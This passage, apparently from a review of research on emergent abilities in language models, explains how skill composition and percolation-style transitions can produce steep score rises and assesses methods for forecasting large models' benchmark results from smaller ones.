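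So in this setting, a researcher who has watched one skill appear can predict several sudden improvements before they happen, but only if the researcher knows every skill's frequency and the skills do not affect one another. Neither condition is likely to hold for ordinary text.

### Tasks that need several skills

Many tasks require more than one skill. If a task requires four, and each works independently with the same probability, the chance of success is that probability raised to the fourth power. When each skill works 50% of the time, the task succeeds 6% of the time. At 70% the success rate is 24%, and at 90% it is 66%.

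The formula is the same as in the argument about scoring rules, but here the probabilities multiply because of the task itself. If a program has to read a file, find the right entries, do a calculation and save the result, a failure at any stage leaves the user with nothing. If each stage has a 0.5 chance of success, the program works about 6% of the time, whatever the scoring rule. Testing the stages separately might help to forecast the rise in working programs, but it wouldn't make that rise less steep.

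In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) found that small image generators suddenly became able to produce new combinations of properties during training. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. The models trained on four of the eight combinations and then had to produce the other four. Three of these differed from the nearest training combination in one property, and the fourth, which the models learned last, differed in two.

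Part of the steepness comes from the score, which multiplies the probabilities that three classifiers assign to the right shape, colour and size. The product is still a reasonable measure, because a large red triangle is the wrong picture if someone asked for a small one. Okawa and colleagues caution against applying their findings directly to large models.

Arora and Goyal (2023) reached a related result for language models in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, without assuming that skills succeed or fail independently. They treat text as short pieces, each of which takes a random set of skills to understand. They also assume that a model's mistakes on simple questions about these pieces closely track its avoidable loss. They use the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, in which increasing both parameters and data tenfold cuts the avoidable loss roughly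 in half.

From this they prove a lower bound. If a model is reasonably good at single skills, a model at ten times the scale is at least as good at pairs of skills, and one at a hundred times the scale is at least as good at sets of four. The proof holds even if the model's mistakes fall on the most damaging pieces of text.

The answer is nearly the same if the skills are independent. To complete a four-skill task 90% of the time, a model must apply each skill correctly 97.4% of the time. Starting from 90% per skill, the error rate has to fall from 10% to 2.6%, which is about two halvings, or a hundredfold increase in scale. Requiring more skills therefore multiplies the scale needed by a predictable factor, just as requiring a longer answer does under exact match. Arora and Goyal do not predict a sharp jump, and they think "slow emergence" better describes what happens on most tasks.

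Their argument also addresses whether models merely repeat what they have read. With 10,000 skills, there are about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> possible sets of four, far more than any training text could cover. A model that can handle even a tenth of these sets must be combining skills in ways it has never seen.

### A threshold that needs an infinite system

The exact threshold in scale for each skill is an assumption of the quantization model. In percolation theory, a threshold results from the combined effect of many links placed at random between the points of a network. When links are scarce, the points form many small clusters. Beyond a critical density of links, one cluster contains a fixed share of all the points, however large the network is.

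Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, applied this to learning which words belong together. Suppose a text mentions walking men, stoic men and walking lawyers. "Man" and "lawyer" are linked through "walk", so a model could infer that lawyers can be stoic too. Nothing links lawyers to telephones, so it has no reason to think that lawyers ring. In a class with *E* things and *K* properties, the large cluster forms once the model has seen a share

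$$p_c \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{EK}}$$

of the possible pairs. With 90 things and 1,800 properties, the numbers in one class of their artificial language, that is about 400 pairs out of 162,000.

Even in an infinite network, the large cluster's share changes slope at the threshold without jumping. It is zero up to that point and then grows in proportion to the distance beyond it.

In a finite network the bend is rounded, because for any fixed number of points the average size of the largest cluster is a polynomial in the probability of a link, and polynomials are smooth. In the simplest kind of random network with *n* points, the largest cluster at the threshold contains a fraction of the points on the order of *n*<sup>−1/3</sup>, which is about 10% for a thousand points, 1% for a million and 0.1% for a billion. The bend gets sharper as the network grows, but it becomes a true corner only in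 an infinite network. If a language model's abilities depend on a transition like this, its scores can therefore show no more than a steep rise.

Lubana and colleagues trained a small language model on their artificial language, with new sentences at every step. It learned the grammar in about 100 steps. Around step 1,000, its ability to match subjects, verbs and objects went from almost nothing to perfect as the loss suddenly dropped. Soon afterwards it became much better at unscrambling sentences. It then learned, more gradually, which descriptions fit which things, reaching 30 to 35%. Memorising pairs from the training text could account for at most 20%, so the model was inferring pairs it had not seen.

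The theory predicts that this last stage begins after a number of steps proportional to the square root of *K*, so four times as many properties should double the wait. The wait did double for matching descriptions to things. For unscrambling sentences that contain descriptions, which depends on that matching ability, the wait became about eight times as long, and Lubana and colleagues can't yet explain why.

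These results do not apply directly to charts that plot performance against model size. The experiment varied the amount of training data, and the network in the theory is made of words, not artificial neurons. The transition in that network becomes sharper when the language has more things and properties, and adding parameters to the model does not change how many the language has.

### Telling the kinds of jump apart

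*From Approximation to Emergence*, a more recent theoretical paper, distinguishes three causes of sharp jumps: the choice of metric, transitions that are smooth in every finite system and sharp only in the limit of infinite size, and the formation of a new mechanism. According to the paper, sharpness in that limit does not by itself prove that a new mechanism has formed.

Continuous scores can expose a jump created by the metric, and experiments that remove or install a mechanism can confirm a jump caused by that mechanism. A finite-size transition should get steeper in larger systems, and its curves should line up after the rescaling that the theory prescribes, as Lubana and colleagues' curves did for descriptions. One curve may need all three checks, because a new mechanism can form gradually in a finite model and exact-match scoring can then make the change look sharper.

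Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, go further and define emergent intelligence by the limit alone. They ask whether performance settles on a value as data, model size and training steps all go to infinity. The answer depends mainly on whether the network's later layers avoid stretching the differences between inputs and become more and more alike. By this test, designs like GPT-2's have a limit, unlike designs like GPT-1's.

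This is a different question from the one Wei and colleagues raised. A score that gradually approaches 100% along a power law has a limit but never jumps. The theory may help explain which designs keep improving as they grow, but it does not explain why GPT-3 became so much better at addition between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

### Other routes to the same curve

The parity experiments show that abrupt learning is compatible with a smooth power law. A smooth loss curve is therefore not evidence that every ability is improving smoothly, nor is it evidence of hidden jumps, because models without any sudden steps also produce power laws. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan earlier derived a power law from how finely a network can divide its data. If the data vary in *d* dimensions, a network with *N* parameters can split them into cells about *N*<sup>−1/d</sup> wide, and its errors shrink as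 a power of that width.

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. They accept that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, since predictions for many tokens improve gradually. They also suggest that quanta may depend on one another, in which case frequency alone would not determine the order in which a network learns them.

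Models that assume separate skills can predict different scaling exponents. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. In the paper's alternative "Domino" model, the time needed to learn *n* skills is proportional to *n* under certain training methods that adapt how much each parameter changes, so the exponents for steps and size are equal. For Michaud's parity networks, which used an adaptive method, that would mean a step exponent of 0.4, closer to the measured 0.45 than the quantization model's 0.29. But if skill frequencies fall exactly as 1/*k*, both models give an exponent of zero for model size, which contradicts observations. A third model, based on geometry, gives more realistic values in that case.

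Difficulty matters as well as frequency. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* varied how many input bits each output bit depended on. With 32 input bits, the models could learn the task when each output bit depended on very few or nearly all of them, but not when it depended on an intermediate number. Every output bit appeared in every training example, so rarity can't explain the failures.

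## Forecasting large models' scores from small ones

In the mathematical models, a researcher who knew how often each skill was useful could calculate when it would appear. Nobody knows these frequencies for real text, so researchers have to predict what a larger language model will do by measuring smaller ones and extending the trend.

Forecasting is another way to test the measurement explanation. If that explanation is right, a good enough measurement of small models should show when the score will rise. A successful forecast wouldn't rule out an abrupt but predictable change in the network. A failed forecast is harder to interpret, since the researchers may have measured the wrong thing.

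A forecaster can fit a curve to small models' scores and extend it to larger models if the scores are already rising. When all the small models score at chance, there is no trend to extend, and forecasters face this situation when predicting a skill no model has yet shown.

### GPT-4's coding results

The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of how often it would solve the programming problems in HumanEval. The predictions came from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, using the formula

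$$-\,\mathrm{mean}\big(\ln(\text{pass rate})\big) = a\,C^{-k}$$

where *C* is the computation, *a* and *k* are positive constants, and the mean is over a group of problems. The product formula gives the same shape if the loss on the answers falls as a power law.

OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

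The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems. The logarithm of a pass rate of zero is undefined, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. For those problems, the result supports the measurement explanation, because low success rates rose along a regular curve over a thousandfold increase in computation. But if GPT-4 had gained a completely new ability, it would have shown up on the problems that small models never solved, which the forecast excluded.

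Also, the formula predicts the average logarithm of the pass rates rather than the usual score, which is the average pass rate. A model that solves one problem 1% of the time and another 81% of the time has an average pass rate of 41%. A model that solves both 9% of the time has the same average logarithm, but its average pass rate is 9%.

### Trends that reverse

OpenAI also reported a task on which extending the trend from smaller models would have mispredicted GPT-4's accuracy. The task, Hindsight Neglect, came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, which depends on the odds and the stakes. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, every good bet in the prompt's solved examples wins and every bad one loses. The test question then describes a good bet that lost or a bad one that won.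 Models that had learned to judge bets by their outcomes got it wrong, and accuracy fell as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, report that a flat overall score can also hide reversals like this. They tested 56 public models on six multiple-choice tasks and sorted the questions by how well the models below the jump had done on them. As training computation increased, performance on the hardest questions got worse and then improved, while performance on the easiest improved, got worse and then improved again. Below the jump, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score barely changed. It rose steeply once models were improving on both kinds of question.

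The scoring cutoff can't explain these reversals, because Wu and Lo used a continuous score based on the right option's share of the total probability the model gave to all the options. With this score, the jump disappeared for questions in Persian but remained for MMLU and arithmetic.

One of the hardest MMLU questions asks which way heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave the right answer an average probability of 0.18, and the option that would be right without the "doesn't" 0.29. Wu and Lo suggest that the models overlooked the negation. But another wrong option also got 0.29, so this can't be the whole explanation.

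Sorting the questions by difficulty could itself produce part of the pattern. If medium-sized models have learned none of the answers but tend to choose option A, while the smallest models choose all options equally often, questions whose answer is A will look easy and the rest will look hard. Scores on the two groups will then diverge as this tendency develops and converge as it fades, even if the models have learned nothing about the subject.

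Wu and Lo turned their observation into a forecasting method. Using only models below the jump, they fitted one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third. They averaged the two curves and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise, while an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy did not. However, they located the start of each jump by eye on graphs that included the rise, and they chose the types of curve to match the patterns they had seen. A forecaster with results from only the smaller models would not have known where to stop fitting or which curves to use.

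### Putting 77 models on one curve

A single model family usually has too few sizes to show the shape of a steep rise. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto therefore combined data from 77 base models in 21 families. Because some families gain more from the same computation than others, they described each model by its scores on standard benchmarks rather than by computation. They reduced these scores to three numbers, which accounted for about 97% of the differences between models. The first reflects general ability, the second gives more weight to reasoning, and the third mainly reflects programming.

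They then assumed that accuracy on a new task follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta\cdot S+\alpha)}}$$

*S* stands for the three numbers, *β* for their weights on this task, and *α* for a constant. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to weaker models and used it to predict the scores of stronger ones on four tasks that Wei's team had labelled emergent. The table gives the root-mean-square error on the stronger models, in percentage points. The last column is the error when they used training computation instead of the three numbers.

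| Task | Error using the three numbers | Error using training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6 | 11 |
| Questions in Persian | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 11 | 25 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10 | 35 |

For the first two tasks, the fit used the 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version. The largest Llama 2 model used about ten times as much. On arithmetic, too many of the 47 already had nearly perfect scores, so the researchers lowered the limit to a quarter of its original value.

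The fitted curves also show how steep a gradual rise can be. Accuracy on three-digit subtraction climbs from 10% to 90% over roughly a sixfold increase in computation, while the same climb for unscrambling words takes about a 160-fold increase. Computation here means the amount a Llama 2 model would need to match each model's ability. A rise as steep as the one in subtraction would fit into the gap between the two largest GPT-3 models and look like a jump. But the formula assumes a smooth curve, so it can't rule out a small break.

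Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. One was Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, almost 60 times as many as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They report that the curves also predicted the new models' scores accurately. This is better evidence than a test on models that already existed, because nobody could adjust the curves to fit the new scores.

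The method needs a model's scores on the standard benchmarks to place it on the curve, so the model must already exist. Predicting an untrained model's performance would require forecasting those scores first, which would add error. The method does show that performance on one task can often be inferred from performance on others. For example, the same approach used weaker models' scores to predict GPT-4's score on AgentBoard, a test of multi-step tasks, to within about six points.

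### Making the jump happen earlier

Ruan and colleagues could forecast large models' scores from models that scored only slightly above chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to do so from models that still scored no better than chance. They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Fine-tuning allowed weaker models to beat chance, and with more examples, still weaker models did so.

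The researchers described accuracy as flat until the pretraining loss *L* falls to a value *E*, and then rising in a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = A\,\max(E-L,\,0)+B$$

*B* is the level of the flat part and *A* the slope of the rise. They found that *E* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*, roughly as

$$E(D) = k\,(\ln D)^{\alpha} + c$$

with constants *k*, *α* and *c*. To forecast when ordinary, untuned models would start to improve, they fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, fitted this curve, and extended it down to the handful of examples in a normal prompt.

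They tested the method on checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used the 3-billion-parameter model to make forecasts and checked them against the larger two. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could still succeed.

| Test | How much more computation the first improved model had used |
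|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Forecasts from checkpoints even earlier in training failed, some by a wide margin. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly missed the 0.1 limit, although forecasts from both an earlier and a later checkpoint succeeded.

An error of 0.1 in loss can also be a large error in scale. Snell and colleagues show this in a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test on which the largest Llama 2 model solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that scores would start to rise once the loss had fallen by another 0.15. They estimated that this would take a Llama 2 model with about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), 4.6 times as many as the largest has. They could not check the prediction because no larger Llama 2 model exists.

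Snell and colleagues don't know why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change in the network, or it might bring out an ability the model already has. On MMLU, it may partly teach small models to answer with a letter, which would explain an earlier rise in scores without any gain in knowledge. In that case, the forecast could still be useful, but it would predict when larger models learn the answer format.

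### Wrong answers make accuracy harder to predict

Even when small models are improving, it may be difficult to forecast large models' accuracy from their progress. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues studied this problem using checkpoints from five model families. They measured how closely the score on each multiple-choice question followed training computation.

On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the correlation between compute and score was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. That fell to about 40% of questions when the score was the right option's share of the probability given to all the listed options. Accuracy weakened the correlation further, and the Brier score did not restore it.

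Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probability that models give to the wrong options as well as the right one. Both tend to rise as models get larger, but not always in the same proportion. Suppose that a small model gives the right answer to a two-option question a probability of 1% and the wrong answer 0.5%, with the rest going to text that is neither. A larger model gives them 4% and 8%. The right answer has become four times as likely, but its share of the probability given to the two options has fallen from 67% to 33%, so the larger model gets the question wrong.

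Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these effects don't cancel out over a whole test, so predicting accuracy would require forecasting the probability a model gives each wrong option on every question. They found some regularity that might make this possible, but the probabilities of wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right answer.

A model's overall score on a test can be easier to predict than its results on individual questions, just as an insurer can forecast the number of claims without knowing who will make them. Researchers have to find out by trying whether such forecasts work for a particular test.

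### How many tests follow a simple curve?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how test scores depend on pretraining loss. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow a simple formula. On the others, models got worse as they grew, improved and then declined, showed no trend, had scores too noisy to reveal one, or improved suddenly. Because sudden improvement was only one of these five patterns, the 39% figure measures how often simple forecasts work and gives little information about how common sharp jumps are.

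The shape of a curve could also depend on the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another that offered a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, one group's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. Lourie and colleagues found that the text used to measure the loss mattered too. On a test of questions asked in conversation, one training dataset looked better than another when they measured loss on web pages, but worse when they used computer code.

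Krajewski and colleagues at Apple had more success by predicting accuracy directly from training computation, with the formula described earlier. They fitted it to their smaller runs and forecast the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points over twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. On LBPP, a programming test, the error was only 1.5 points, but this was 13% of the score because the models solved so few of the problems.

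They also compared their direct method with the common practice of forecasting the loss first and then converting it to accuracy. The average relative error was 2.0% for the direct method and more than 6% for the two-step methods. They attribute the difference to errors in the first step growing in the second.

These results are compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models in a consistent way, used twelve popular benchmarks, and excluded runs near chance from the fits. They say that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of computation, which varies by task. When they trained models only on C4, a collection of web text, scores on mathematics and programming stayed at chance, so a curve fitted to their main experiments would not have forecast those scores.

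Researchers have not solved the problem since. *Small-Scale Experiments* (August 2026) still describes the record of such forecasts as mixed. It adds that carefully chosen metrics can remove some of the irregularity but not all of it.

### Counting rare successes

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested forecasts on problems where models write out an answer. They gave Pythia models of different sizes many attempts at 128 word problems from GSM8K and measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Like PassUntil, this can detect skills that an ordinary test would score as zero. For each *k*, they fitted

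$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k) = E + \frac{B}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where *E*, *B* and *α* are constants. They then tried to predict the result of the most expensive model, which has 12 billion parameters, from cheaper ones.

With 1 or 100 attempts, the forecasts were reliable once the fit included models that used about a hundredth of the target model's computation. With 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models that used about a thirtieth. When only models that used less computation than this were available, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

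For both one attempt and a hundred attempts, the error settled at about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate, which can mean a larger percentage error in the pass rate itself. If the true rate is 1.8%, for example, the forecast could be anywhere between about 1.2% and 2.7%.

The formula can also be badly wrong far beyond the data. For a single attempt, the fitted value of *E* was about 2, so the predicted pass rate could never exceed e<sup>−2</sup>, or about 14%, however much computation went into training. OpenAI reported 92% for GPT-4 on the same benchmark. GPT-4 had seen some of GSM8K's training problems and differed from Pythia in many other ways, so its score doesn't refute the formula for Pythia, but it does show that the 14% limit doesn't apply to language models in general.

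The researchers also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability that a model gives to a correct written solution. The constants in this version were stable even when the fit used only models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's computation. Overall, its forecasts were about as accurate as the other version's. It would be harder to use for a model that hasn't been trained yet, because one would first have to forecast that probability.

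### Forecasts made in advance

Most of these studies are backtests. The researchers already had the large models' scores, left them out of the fit and checked whether the formula could predict them. A forecast made before anyone knows the result is a stricter test.

| Study | How far ahead | Small models' performance | Result known when the forecast was made? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, programming | 1,000 times the computation | Had solved every problem at least once | No |
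| Ruan and colleagues, newer models | Up to almost 60 times the parameters of Llama 2 7B | Often slightly above chance | No, but the method needs the new models' other scores |
| Snell and colleagues, four tests | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation | At or very near chance before fine-tuning | Yes |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 6.7 times the computation | At least five points above chance | Yes |
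| Schaeffer and colleagues, word problems | About 100 times the computation | Rare successes | Yes |

The longest-range forecast covered problems that small models could already solve occasionally. When the small models still scored at chance, forecasts extended to at most about four times their scale, and that result came from a backtest.

Backtests can make a method look better than it is, because researchers who know the answer can choose the formula that comes closest to it. Snell and colleagues compared several formulas on the same four tests and found that the one with the logarithm generally worked best. This is a reasonable way to develop a method, but researchers need new tests to find out how well the chosen formula predicts other results.

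The choice of tasks creates another bias. Snell and colleagues used four tests on which larger models were known to have improved, so a method that always predicted that improvement would come soon would also have done fairly well. A backtest also needs tasks on which larger models stayed at chance to measure how often a method predicts jumps that don't happen.

Even a method with no false alarms would work only for abilities that someone has thought to test. Snell's method needs hundreds of examples of the task for fine-tuning. The others need questions with known answers, and OpenAI's also needs small models that sometimes answer them correctly. Nobody could have used these methods to forecast GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning before someone thought to look for it. A developer can list dangerous skills in advance and write tests for them, but a good record of forecasting scores on those tests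 is little evidence about an ability that isn't on the list.
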